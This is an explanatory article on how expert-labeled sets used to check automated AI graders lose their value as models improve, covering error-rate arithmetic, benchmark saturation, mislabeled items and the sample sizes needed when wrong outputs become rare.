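# How expert-labeled sets for checking AI graders go stale as models improve

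## What a trusted labeled set tells you about a grader

An automated grader is a program that checks whether an AI model's output is correct or meets a stated standard. It can be a set of software tests, a reward model (a neural network trained to predict human ratings), or an ordinary language model with written grading instructions. Developers use graders to evaluate models, combining the grades into a score they report. They also use the grades as rewards in training, where an algorithm adjusts the model to produce outputs that get higher rewards. Researchers call the model being graded the policy, whether it is being trained or only tested.

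Developers use programs to grade AI output because human experts are slow and expensive. In OpenAI's *PaperBench* benchmark, AI agents try to replicate machine-learning papers, and grading a single attempt could take an expert tens of hours (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025). The benchmark's language-model judge did it for about $66. Software tests are cheaper still, but Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* warns that they can reject valid answers that take an unexpected form, and there is no test suite for a research summary or medical advice. Language-model graders can assess such work, but they also make mistakes, and Anthropic's guide says they require calibration against human graders.

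In training, those mistakes affect what the policy learns. In a common setup, formalized in *RubricArmor* (2026), the grader uses a rubric of several criteria for each prompt and marks each criterion pass or fail. The reward is the fraction passed. *Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) trained the same small model on medical and science rubrics with five different language-model judges, and the choice of judge alone made the resulting scores vary substantially.

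To measure how often a grader errs, a developer needs a trusted set, which is a collection of outputs whose correct verdicts are already known. The developer chooses prompts, samples outputs from one or more policies, and has experts judge each output, then runs the grader on the same outputs and compares the verdicts. *Build an expert judge*, a guide for web developers from Google's Chrome for Developers, suggests 30 to 50 samples. In its method, the experts agree on a rubric, then mark each sample pass or fail with a written reason. If there are three or more experts, the majority decides. PaperBench includes a larger set, JudgeEval, built by grading partial replications of five papers by hand on each criterion.

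Experts disagree too. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of a medical benchmark, two physicians judged 911 items and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.51, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The project therefore checked its graders against adjudicated labels. The arithmetic below simplifies by treating the experts' settled verdict as the truth.

### One table of 200 outputs

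Suppose a trusted set holds 200 outputs from one policy. The experts find 120 of them correct and 80 wrong. The grader, run on the same 200, produces this table:

| | Expert: correct | Expert: wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader accepts | 108 | 16 | 124 |
| Grader rejects | 12 | 64 | 76 |
| Total | 120 | 80 | 200 |

The **true-accept rate** is the share of correct outputs that the grader accepts: 108 of 120, or 90%. Statisticians call it sensitivity, or the true positive rate. The **false-accept rate** is the share of wrong outputs that the grader accepts: 16 of 80, or 20%. Many papers report its complement, specificity, which is 80% here. **Agreement** is the share of all outputs on which grader and expert give the same verdict: 108 plus 64 out of 200, or 86%. (Some guides flip the labels. Chrome for Developers treats a failure as the "positive" finding, so a false positive in that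 guide is a good output that the grader rejected.)

People often quote agreement alone, but graders with the same agreement can give very different estimates of a policy's success rate. The grader in the table made 28 mistakes, which gives it 86% agreement, and the policy's true accuracy is 60%. A lenient grader with the same agreement might make all 28 mistakes by accepting wrong outputs. It would accept those and all 120 correct outputs, and report a success rate of 74%. A harsh grader whose 28 mistakes were all rejections of correct outputs would report 46%.

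*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves the general version. Except at extreme accuracies, if a grader's agreement rate is *r*, its score for a policy can be off by as much as 1 − *r* in either direction. Scores for two policies can be off in opposite directions, so agreement guarantees the right ranking only if their true scores differ by more than 2(1 − *r*), which is 28 points in the example. Leading models often differ by a few points at most. The paper concludes that, without further assumptions, a grader would need agreement above 99% on every model compared.

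### How grader error becomes a wrong score

The 124 acceptances in the table come from two places, 108 from correct outputs and 16 from wrong ones. Dividing by 200 gives an identity that holds for any grader and any collection of outputs:

acceptance rate = accuracy × true-accept rate + (1 − accuracy) × false-accept rate

With the numbers above, the grader accepts 0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.62 of the answers, so a developer who reports the raw acceptance rate says 62% when the true accuracy is 60%. The error is small only because the grader's two kinds of mistake nearly cancel at this level of accuracy. With the same grader error rates, a policy that is right 30% of the time scores 41%, and one that is right 90% of the time scores 83%.

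So the same grader overstates the accuracy of weak policies and understates that of strong ones. The crossover comes at an accuracy equal to the false-accept rate divided by the sum of the false-accept rate and the share of correct outputs rejected (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025, *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*). Here that is 0.20 / 0.30, or about 67%. Each point of real improvement raises the reported score by the true-accept rate minus the false-accept rate, a difference known as Youden's J. Here J is 0.70, so a policy that improves from 60% to 90% appears to gain 21 points instead of 30. A grader with a J of zero accepts wrong and correct outputs at the same rate.

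Since the identity is just algebra, it also runs backward:

accuracy = (acceptance rate − false-accept rate) / (true-accept rate − false-accept rate)

Plugging in 0.62 gives 0.42 / 0.70, or 60%. Epidemiologists have used this correction since the 1970s to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee and colleagues recommend it for language-model graders, with the two rates estimated from a human-labeled set. The correction works even when the new policy is much better or worse than the one in the labeled set, because accuracy is the unknown it solves for. But the two rates must still hold for the new policy. Lee and colleagues assume they do, because the grader and its instructions stay the same. They also point out that labeled sets are expensive, so developers collect them in advance and leave them fixed.

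The assumption can fail badly. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. Gemma was actually 4.8 points ahead, but raw verdicts from the grader, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. The grader's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's, which means it could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Correcting both scores with the same pair of error rates widened Gemma's apparent deficit to 33 points. On math questions, J did not clearly differ between the two models. These results are evidence that error rates depend on which model wrote the answers, but not that they change between an old policy and its successor, which neither comparison tested.

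### Reference answers and verdicts

People tend to use "label" for two different things that experts can supply, reference answers and verdicts. A reference answer states what a correct response to a prompt contains, so it can be used with any model's response to that prompt. A verdict is an expert's judgment of one particular output.

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, collected both reference answers and verdicts on model responses. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with full reference answers, spending roughly an hour on each. One asks how a two-year telephone lease affects a company's accounts, and the reference answer calculates an expense of $7,875 for the year. That figure will be as useful for checking next year's models as it was for checking the models available at the time. The team then gathered 1,200 responses from six models, to these questions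 and to 40 from an older benchmark, and had three annotators judge each response. A verdict that one model got the lease question wrong doesn't show how another model will handle it. Krumdick and colleagues note in a footnote that covering more models would take new rounds of annotation, so they chose a varied group over a recent one.

Every grader the team tested agreed more closely with the experts when it had a human-written reference answer, and a small model with references could outperform GPT-4o without them. But the references have to be correct. GPT-4 wrote the 40 references that came with the older benchmark, and 15 of them had a wrong answer or invalid reasoning.

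A reference answer usually isn't enough to measure a grader, because someone still has to decide whether each new free-form response matches the reference, and the grader might get that same decision wrong. When the comparison is mechanical, as with a multiple-choice letter or a single final number, the answer key is enough to label new outputs with almost no work, so evaluators can rebuild a trusted set whenever the policy changes.

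This matters most in training, which changes the model by design. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) chose its grader with unusual care, comparing five candidates with reference judgments on 40 responses and picking the one with the highest average correlation, 0.71. Those responses came from the base policy, the model before training. The chosen grader then supplied the rewards for all the training runs. It may have been the right choice throughout, but the 40 responses are evidence only about the start of training.

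### Telling policies apart and telling graders apart

"Discriminating power" is also used in two ways. For a benchmark or a rubric, it usually means the ability to tell policies apart. *EvoRubrics* (2026) uses it in this sense when it argues that fixed rubrics stop being discriminative as a policy evolves in training, because once every response meets the criteria, the scores no longer show which response is better.

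A trusted set's discriminating power is its ability to separate better graders from worse ones and expose the errors each makes. A set can separate policies without separating graders, and the reverse. Suppose one policy gets 40% of a set of hard prompts right and another gets 60%, and every wrong output is a blank page. The prompts separate the policies very well but can't separate the graders, because any grader can reject a blank page. Now suppose both policies get 50% right, and their wrong outputs look polished but fail at one hard-to-spot step. The policies tie, but a careful grader and a careless one produce very different results. When a trusted set goes stale, it mainly loses its ability to separate graders.

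### What changes when the policy improves

*On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which tests graders on responses from older and newer models, helps explain how this happens. It treats a grader's input as a draw from two distributions. The question distribution covers what policies are asked, including subject and difficulty. The response distribution covers style, the content a model of given ability can produce, and the quirks of its model family. Either distribution can shift without the other. New users or harder tasks shift the questions, and a better policy shifts the responses even if the prompts never change.

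A trusted set contains outputs sampled at one point in time. Apart from any randomness in the grader, rerunning the same grader on the set a year later will still give 90% true accepts, 20% false accepts and 86% agreement. Those figures remain accurate for the 200 old outputs, but the developer wants figures for outputs sampled from the current policy, which the literature calls on-policy.

The false-accept rate is especially likely to go stale because it averages over different kinds of error. Suppose that 60 of the 80 wrong outputs in the table contain arithmetic slips, of which the grader accepts 4, and the other 20 rest on a hidden false assumption, of which it accepts 12. The grader then accepts 16 of the 80, which gives the 20% rate in the table. Suppose the policy then improves to 80% accuracy, mostly by making fewer arithmetic slips, so that three-quarters of its remaining errors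 rest on false assumptions. The grader still accepts each kind of error at the same rate as before, but its overall false-accept rate rises to about 47%.

If the true-accept rate stays at 90%, the identity gives an acceptance rate of 81%, which happens to be close to the true 80%. A developer who corrects this raw score using the stale set's rates gets 88%, a worse estimate. In a training run, the same shift would mean that nearly half of the policy's wrong outputs earn a reward, while the estimate from the trusted set is still one in five.

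A trusted set can go stale in three ways. First, its items can become too easy, so every serious grader grades the old outputs correctly and the set no longer shows which grader is better. Second, wrong outputs can become rare as the policy improves. A fresh random sample then has too few of them to measure the false-accept rate, and agreement mostly reflects how the grader treats correct work. Third, the policy can start making kinds of errors that aren't in the set, so a grader keeps its high score on the set while accepting those errors in current outputs.

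## When the items become too easy to separate graders

Exam designers describe each question, or item, with two numbers. Difficulty is usually the share of test takers who get the item right. Discrimination is how much more often strong test takers get it right than weak ones. In a trusted set, the test takers are graders and the items are labeled outputs. A grader gets an item right when its verdict matches the experts' label.

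An item that every grader gets right adds one point to every grader's total, so it carries no information about which grader is better. The same goes for an item that every grader gets wrong. In a standard model from test theory, a test taker of ability θ gets an item right with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where *b* is the item's difficulty and *a* its discrimination. The information that the item provides about θ is a²P(1 − P), which peaks when P is one half and falls toward zero as P approaches 1. For the same *a*, it takes about 13 items that a grader gets right 98% of the time to provide as much information as one item that it gets right half the time.

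Discrimination can also be negative, meaning that better graders miss an item more often than worse ones. Exam designers treat that as a hint that the answer key is wrong.

### Two graders and 200 items

Suppose grader A matches the experts on 98% of a 200-item set and grader B on 96%. The standard error of the difference is √(0.98 × 0.02/200 + 0.96 × 0.04/200), or about 1.7 points. The 2-point gap is about 1.2 standard errors, short of the usual threshold of about 2. The set would need roughly 560 items for the same gap to reach that threshold.

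That calculation treats the two scores as if they came from separate sets. But both graders judged the same outputs, so it's better to compare them item by item and count only the items on which they differ. A made 4 mistakes and B made 8. If B made all of A's mistakes plus four more, they differ on four items and A is right on all of them. If the graders were equally good, one of them would be right on all four one time in eight. If A and B share no mistakes, they differ on 12 items and A is right on 8. Equally good graders would split 12 items at least that unevenly about 39% of the time. Either way, at least 188 of the 200 expert labels don't help show which grader is better. To pass the conventional 5% test, A would have to be right on at least six of the items on which they differ, even if B were right on none.

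The problem gets worse as graders improve, even if one grader always makes twice as many mistakes as the other. At error rates of 32% and 16%, the gap on 200 items is 3.8 standard errors. At 8% and 4% it is 1.7, and at 4% and 2% it is 1.2, as in the example. This happens because the gap shrinks in proportion to the error rates, while the standard error shrinks only with their square root.

### An index of saturation

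Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, turned this idea into an index and applied it to 60 text benchmarks. They call a benchmark saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are close to the highest level that seems reachable. If the top models are tied but well below that level, they call it stagnation. The index uses the best score *s₁*, the fifth-best score *s₅* and the number of items *n*:

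SE = √( s₁(1 − s₁)/√n + s₅(1 − s₅)/√n )

saturation index = exp( −((s₁ − s₅)/SE)² )

The saturation index runs from 0 to 1, and higher means more saturated. On Math-500, a set of 500 math problems, the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%. The standard error is 3.4 points, much more than the 1-point spread, and the index is 0.92.

The formula uses √*n* where an ordinary standard error would use *n*. Akhtar and colleagues chose this because their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to hundreds of thousands, and with plain *n* the largest would look unsaturated almost automatically. The Math-500 index, for example, would drop to 0.14. When the team tried plain *n* on all 60 benchmarks, the ranking from most to least saturated hardly changed (a correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same one of five bands. So the index is more trustworthy for ranking benchmarks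 than for counting how many are saturated.

The team rated 29 of the 60 benchmarks as highly saturated, with an index of at least 0.7, and 14 of those scored 0.9 or above. Age and size were the most consistent predictors. About 43% of benchmarks less than two years old were saturated, against 55% of those more than five years old. This trend wasn't statistically significant on its own but held up in a regression with the other factors. Larger benchmarks were less saturated, though part of that effect comes from the index formula, which includes *n*. Expert-curated benchmarks were less saturated than others of similar age. Keeping the test data private made no detectable difference, but this evidence is weak because only four of the 60 were private.

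All of these benchmarks except RewardBench test policies rather than graders, but the same arithmetic applies to any score averaged over a fixed set. If the best five graders scored between 96% and 98% on a 200-item trusted set, the index would be 0.91.

The causes of benchmark saturation may apply less to trusted sets. Akhtar and colleagues suspect that older benchmarks saturate because developers have spent years optimizing against them, and a company's private set of 200 outputs gets much less optimization. But developers build graders on the same language models that keep improving, so graders can get better at judging old outputs even if nobody tunes them on the set. Trusted sets also tend to be small.

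### RewardBench and its successors

RewardBench became the most widely used test of reward models. Each of its 2,985 items has a prompt, a better response and a worse one (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024, *RewardBench*). The grader scores the two responses separately and gets the item right if it scores the better one higher. Random guessing would get about 50% of the items right.

Many pairs were lopsided from the start. In the Chat section, one subset compares responses from GPT-4 Turbo and Alpaca 7B, a small model from early 2023, and another compares Llama 2 Chat 70B with Guanaco 13B. The code items pair working programs with buggy ones. The best open reward model in the paper scored 89.0 overall, and small reward models had already reached 100% on some subsets.

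In the paper's own results, the easy items did little to separate the top graders. The top 11 had overall scores from 75.4 to 89.0. On Chat, all 11 scored between 96.6% and 99.4%, and the grader ranked third overall scored highest. On Chat Hard, which includes trick questions and answers to subtly different prompts, their scores ranged from 50.7% to 76.8%.

By October 2024, top scores on RewardBench's math and code items had reached 97%, and Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) called those items very saturated in *JudgeBench*. They suspected contamination, because many developers train reward models on the public dataset behind the math items. The same month, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reported that, among top reward models, higher RewardBench scores had become associated with worse results from the policies trained on their rewards. Researchers were still using RewardBench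 in June 2026, when *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) compared judges on both it and its successor. Part of the RewardBench score still came from telling GPT-4 Turbo's answers from Alpaca's.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), the successor to *RewardBench*, has 1,865 prompts, most of them previously unused questions from real chatbot users. Twenty models and some humans wrote the responses. For most prompts, the grader picks the one correct response out of four, so guessing gets 25%. Graders scored about 20 points lower on average than on the original, and the best reached 84.1%.

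Some of that drop probably comes from the format. A grader that prefers a correct response to a wrong one 90% of the time will beat three wrong ones only 73% of the time, if the comparisons are independent. The harder format does help to separate graders. Under the same assumption, graders that win 98% and 96% of single comparisons would score about 94% and 88% with four responses, and the gap between them on 200 prompts would grow from 1.2 to 2.0 standard errors. But using three times as many pairs would have the same effect, and someone still has to produce and check the extra responses.

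The best graders already had almost perfect scores on parts of RewardBench 2 when it was released. The top scores were 98.4% on Focus, which tests whether a grader can spot off-topic answers, and 96.9% on Safety. Most of the room for improvement was in precise instruction following, with prompts such as "Answer without the letter u", where the leading graders scored between 35% and 66%.

To make JudgeBench difficult, Tan and colleagues had GPT-4o answer hard questions several times each and kept only the questions it sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. From these they built 350 pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect answer by the same model, so that style wouldn't give the answer away. A judge sees each pair twice, in both orders, and the item counts as wrong if its choice changes, which is how some judges score below 50%.

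GPT-4o scored 56.6% as a judge of its own answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the general-purpose models, scored 64.3%. Reasoning models did much better. OpenAI's o3-mini, a small model from early 2025, scored 80.9% overall and got all 42 coding pairs right. These scores and those for RewardBench 2 date from 2025. Models have improved a lot since then, so the best current graders would probably do better on both.

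Tan and colleagues also rebuilt the set with 270 pairs of answers written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Sonnet's score as a judge fell from 64.3% to 44.8%, while GPT-4o's fell only from 56.6% to 53.9%. Sonnet went from being about 8 points better than GPT-4o at judging GPT-4o's answers to about 9 points worse at judging its own. The two sets have somewhat different mixes of questions, which may explain some of the change. Still, an item's difficulty depends on which model wrote the output as well as on the question, so a set of one model's outputs can rank graders in the wrong order for another model's.

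### Good agreement, poor choices

Easy items also do harm when they make up only part of a set, because they raise the agreement rate without testing what the developer needs. Suppose a set has 100 prompts with two outputs each. Both outputs are correct on 45 prompts, both are wrong on another 45, and only one is correct on the last 10. A grader that can tell easy prompts from hard ones, but can't tell two answers to the same prompt apart, would accept both outputs in the first group, reject both in the second, and give both the same verdict on each prompt in the third. It would agree with the experts on 190 of the 200 outputs, or 95%, but would be useless for choosing the better answer to any prompt.

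Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, found a milder version of this in practice. The task was best-of-4 selection, in which a system generates four responses to a prompt and uses a grader to pick one. On a scale of 0 to 100, GPT-5 scored Llama models' responses to 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Across all responses, its scores correlated at 0.47 with the dataset's reference scores, which many teams would consider decent. Among responses to the same prompt, the correlation was 0.27.

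This is because differences between prompts accounted for most of the variation, 74% in GPT-5's scores and 81% in the reference scores. Some prompts get better responses than others, whichever model answers, and a grader can detect this without being able to rank the responses to any one prompt. GPT-5 picked the best of the four responses 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Its choices achieved only 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have achieved.

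Ties made things worse, because GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and two-thirds of the pairs it scored were tied. When Landesberg had it compare two responses directly, ties fell from 60% to 4% of pairs and the captured improvement rose from 21% to 61%. Some of those pairs included a deliberately bad response, which inflates the result, and the gains didn't always hold when the choice was among four responses.

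Landesberg notes that an overall correlation can be adequate for comparing policies across many prompts. It's the wrong measure for a developer who wants to pick among answers to one prompt, and probably also for training methods that reward a policy's better attempts at the same prompt, although the paper didn't test training. A trusted set can measure how well a grader picks among answers to one prompt only if it has both right and wrong answers to the same prompts, as JudgeBench does by design.

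### Label errors near the ceiling

Experts mislabel some outputs, and those mistakes matter more as graders improve. Suppose 2% of a set's labels are wrong and a grader's mistakes are unrelated to those errors. If the grader is wrong on 20% of outputs, about one in 13 of its disagreements with the labels comes from a wrong label. If the grader is wrong on 2%, half of its disagreements do. A perfect grader would score 98%, and a grader can only score higher by repeating some of the experts' mistakes.

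The best-documented case is SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues. A model writes a fix without seeing the tests, which then act as the grader by accepting or rejecting it. Three software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems, from which OpenAI kept the 500. In early 2026, progress had slowed, with the top score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models.

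OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found material flaws in 59.4%. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required implementation details that the task never mentioned. For example, one problem's tests imported a function by a specific name, so many valid fixes failed at the import. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the problem description had left out.

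The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which were ones a strong model had trouble with. Flaws matter most in these problems. OpenAI found about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the full benchmark. If no legitimate fix could pass those, the highest legitimate score would be about 84%, barely above the best score at the time. GPT-5.2 still got past some of the flaws, solving 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, its reasoning drew on the software's release notes. OpenAI also found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce some of the original fixes or problem descriptions from memory, and it stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

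OpenAI recommended a harder replacement, SWE-Bench Pro. Pass rates on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the second audit that followed, in which AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 tasks to be broken and a separate group of engineers judged 249 to be. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. Some of these flaws had the opposite effect from most of those in the first audit. The engineers found that for 9.4% of the tasks, the main problem was tests that checked too little, so incomplete fixes could pass.

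Sets written by academic experts also contain wrong reference answers. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a close review of 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard expert-written questions. The reference answer was incorrect or physically impossible in 16 of them.

The easiest response for someone maintaining a trusted set is to recheck the items that the best graders get "wrong", particularly those where several of them agree with each other against the label. This won't catch every bad label, because a grader that makes the same mistake as the expert will match the label.

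### Harder items, stricter scoring and other uses

Collecting harder items can help separate graders again, but the effect can wear off quickly. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) built the benchmark in *Humanity's First Exam* from questions that people find easy and models sometimes miss, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. In May and June 2026, they tried candidate questions four times each on five models and kept only those that at least one model missed at least once. By November, the top five of the 18 models tested answered 96% to 98% of the 544 questions correctly on a single try.

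A single wrong answer in 20 attempts was enough for a question to pass the filter. Because the five models included a lightweight one, a question could pass even if the strongest models never missed it. A developer who fills a trusted set with outputs that one grader misjudged once should likewise expect some items that the strongest graders never get wrong.

Stricter scoring separated the models more clearly. Kelly and colleagues grouped the questions into families of four close variants and also counted how often a model answered the whole family correctly on every repeated attempt. On that measure, the top five models ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%, a spread of about 12 points, compared with 2 points on single attempts. The same method should work for graders, with each one judging an output and lightly reworded versions of it several times and getting credit only if every verdict is right.

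Another option is to keep the outputs and compare them in more detail. *SEAL* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) took eight models with nearly tied scores on each of four saturated benchmarks and had a language model judge their answers in knockout tournaments, with more detailed checklists in the later rounds. The rankings closely matched those from judging every pair, at about a third of the cost on the coding benchmark. But a language model also judged the full set of pairs, so the match is not evidence that either method agrees with experts.

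A saturated set may also be worth keeping with few changes. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) argues this for CORE-Bench, which tests whether AI agents can reproduce the results of published papers from their code and data. After accuracy saturated, the researchers corrected errors in the benchmark and added 19 tasks, mostly from fields it hadn't covered, such as physics and engineering. They found the corrected version still useful for measuring efficiency and reliability, and for separating the model's contribution from that of the scaffold, the software around it. The paper argues more broadly that retiring a benchmark as soon as accuracy levels off treats accuracy as the only thing worth measuring.

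If three graders all score 97% on an old trusted set, a developer can still use the set to compare their costs and check whether each gives the same verdict when run twice on the same item. The set can also serve as a regression test for the next version of a grader. These uses don't require the set to show which grader would be more accurate on the current policy's outputs.

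## When wrong outputs become rare

A developer can test a grader on the current policy by having experts label a fresh random sample of the policy's outputs. This avoids the problem of old, easy items, but it works less well as the policy improves, because only wrong outputs count toward the false-accept rate and a better policy produces fewer of them. A sample of 200 outputs contains about 80 wrong ones if the policy is 60% accurate, 10 if it is 95% accurate and 2 if it is 99% accurate.

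Ten wrong outputs give only a very rough estimate of a grader's false-accept rate. If the grader accepts 2 of them, the estimate is 20%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 51%. If it accepts 16 out of 80, the estimate is also 20%, and the interval runs from 13% to 30%.

### How many labels it takes

If a developer expects a false-accept rate of *f* and wants to know it to within a margin *L* at 95% confidence, the standard formula is

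wrong outputs needed = 1.96² × f(1 − f) / L²

For a rate near 20% and a margin of 5 points, that is 3.84 × 0.16 / 0.0025, or about 246 wrong outputs. In a random sample, the experts have to label all the correct outputs too, so

labels needed = wrong outputs needed / (1 − accuracy)

| Share of the policy's outputs that are wrong | Wrong outputs in 200 labels | Labels needed to find 246 |
|---|---|---|
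| 30% | 60 | 820 |
| 5% | 10 | 4,920 |
| 1% | 2 | 24,600 |

Each time the policy halves its error rate, the labeling job doubles. Halving the margin quadruples it.

Medical researchers have the same problem when they evaluate a test for a rare disease. Malhotra and Indrayan (2010), in *A simple nomogram for sample size for estimating sensitivity and specificity*, credit Buderer (1996) with the version of the sample-size formula that divides by prevalence. They also cite a survey in which only one of 40 diagnostic studies in leading ophthalmology journals reported calculating a sample size in advance.

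The imbalance can be large even when the disease isn't very rare. *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel* describes a trial in which researchers assumed that an average of 10% of participants would have each infection. They needed 1,383 participants to measure how many infections the test caught, but only 82 to measure how often it correctly cleared people who didn't have the infection. Some infections were rarer, so the researchers planned to add archived and artificially prepared specimens. AI developers can likewise search for wrong outputs, but the resulting sample is no longer random.

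### Zero false accepts, and sets of thirty

Sometimes a grader rejects every wrong output in the set. If its true false-accept rate is *f*, the chance that it rejects all *n* wrong outputs is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *f* gives the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval, roughly 3/*n*.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded surgeons of it when some were claiming zero deaths or complications from endoscopic operations, and recommended it for *n* above 30. If a grader rejects all of 60 wrong outputs, the true rate at which it accepts wrong outputs could still be as high as 5%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes 300 wrong outputs, which means labeling about 30,000 randomly sampled outputs if the policy errs 1% of the time.

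The Chrome for Developers guide suggests 30 to 50 expert labels, plus a final check on 15 to 20 new ones. If the policy errs 30% of the time, 30 labels include about nine wrong outputs, and a grader that rejects all nine could still have a false-accept rate of 28%. (The rule of three, which is less accurate for such small numbers, gives 33%.) If the policy errs 5% of the time, there is a 21% chance that the 30 labels include no wrong outputs. If it errs 1% of the time, the chance is 74%.

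The guide's running example is an app that writes company mottos. The guide assumes that toxic mottos are rare and recommends aiming for a judge that catches all of them. But to show that the judge misses fewer than about 5%, a developer would need to test it on 60 toxic mottos without a miss. The guide also recommends resampling the labeled data to check that a good score isn't luck, but this doesn't help when the set has very few toxic mottos. If it has two and the judge caught both, the judge will catch every toxic motto in every resample, so the variance will be zero.

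Thirty labels can still show whether the experts agree on the rubric and whether the grader is badly misreading it, but they can't show that the grader rarely accepts wrong outputs.

### Agreement can rise while error detection collapses

Agreement is much easier to measure, because every labeled output counts toward it. It's also a weighted average:

agreement = accuracy × true-accept rate + (1 − accuracy) × (1 − false-accept rate)

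As accuracy rises, the second term gets less weight. Suppose a grader always accepts 98% of correct outputs. When the policy is 60% accurate, the grader accepts 30% of the wrong outputs. Once the policy reaches 95% accuracy, its remaining errors are harder to spot, and the grader accepts 80% of them.

| | Earlier policy | Later policy |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% | 95% |
| True-accept rate | 98% | 98% |
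| False-accept rate | 30% | 80% |
| Agreement | 86.8% | 94.1% |
| Youden's J | 0.68 | 0.18 |
| Score the grader reports | 70.8% | 97.1% |

The grader now catches 20% of errors, down from 70%, but its agreement with the experts has risen by 7 points. A grader that accepted every output would have even higher agreement, 95% on the later policy.

When few outputs are wrong, an AI grader can agree with experts most of the time and still miss most of the errors. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, had language models write feedback on 366 buggy programs by high-school students. Experts judged the feedback from six of the models, and 14 models then judged the same feedback. Most of the 14 accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so a judge that accepted 96% of the valid feedback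 and rejected 25% of the invalid feedback would agree with the experts about 91% of the time.

Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected 53.5% of the invalid feedback, the most of any judge, but accepted only 83.8% of the valid feedback, the least of any judge. On the same mix of feedback, its agreement would be about 82%. Its J is 0.37, compared with 0.21 for a judge that accepts 96% of valid feedback and rejects 25% of invalid feedback. A developer choosing by agreement would not pick Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though it was the best at finding errors. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be less lenient.

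In the same data, experts had to label more feedback from a better model to find each invalid piece. They labeled roughly 900 pieces each from GPT-4 and Claude Opus 3, and found 123 invalid ones from GPT-4 but only 40 from Opus, the most accurate of the six models.

### Why agreement doesn't limit bias

Dorner and colleagues' result that a grader with agreement *r* can misstate a policy's accuracy by 1 − *r* in either direction is their Proposition 2, and the proof is short. Call the share of correct outputs that the grader rejects its false-reject rate. Then

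disagreement = (1 − accuracy) × false-accept rate + accuracy × false-reject rate

bias = (1 − accuracy) × false-accept rate − accuracy × false-reject rate

The disagreement rate, 1 − *r*, is the rate of false accepts plus the rate of false rejections. The bias, which is the reported score minus the true accuracy, is the rate of false accepts minus the rate of false rejections. The score is therefore too high by 1 − *r* if the grader makes only false accepts, and too low by the same amount if it makes only false rejections.

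The proposition's worst overstatement occurs only when the grader accepts every correct output. Such a grader agrees with the experts at least as often as the policy is right, so the worst overstatement is possible only if *r* is at least as high as the policy's accuracy. This condition matters for strong policies. If a policy is 95% accurate, no grader can overstate its score by more than 5 points, because only 5% of its outputs are wrong.

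A grader can also report the right score without being able to distinguish right outputs from wrong ones. If it accepts a random 95% of the outputs of a policy that is 95% accurate, it reports 95% and agrees with the experts 90.5% of the time. Dorner and colleagues prove that such a case exists for every agreement rate from 50% to just under 100%. High agreement isn't necessary for a good ranking, either. In one of their experiments, a judge ranked models almost perfectly even though it had the right answer only 60% of the time and otherwise used a random wrong one.

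### What balanced accuracy and kappa repair

Balanced accuracy is the average of the true-accept rate and the share of wrong outputs that the grader rejects. It gives the two classes equal weight, however rare one is. It equals (J + 1)/2, so it ranks graders the same way J does. A grader that accepts everything gets 0.50. In the example above, balanced accuracy falls from 0.84 to 0.59.

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) argue in *Balanced Accuracy* that developers should use that metric to choose judges. In one of their examples, from a company's internal data, 83 of 1,000 outputs violated a safety policy. Judge A caught 63 violations and wrongly flagged 133 acceptable outputs. Judge B caught 47 and wrongly flagged 69. B has the higher plain accuracy, 90% to 85%, but A has the higher balanced accuracy, 0.81 to 0.75. A is the better choice for comparing how often different models commit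 violations, because its higher J (the share of violations caught minus the share of acceptable outputs wrongly flagged) preserves more of the true difference between the models.

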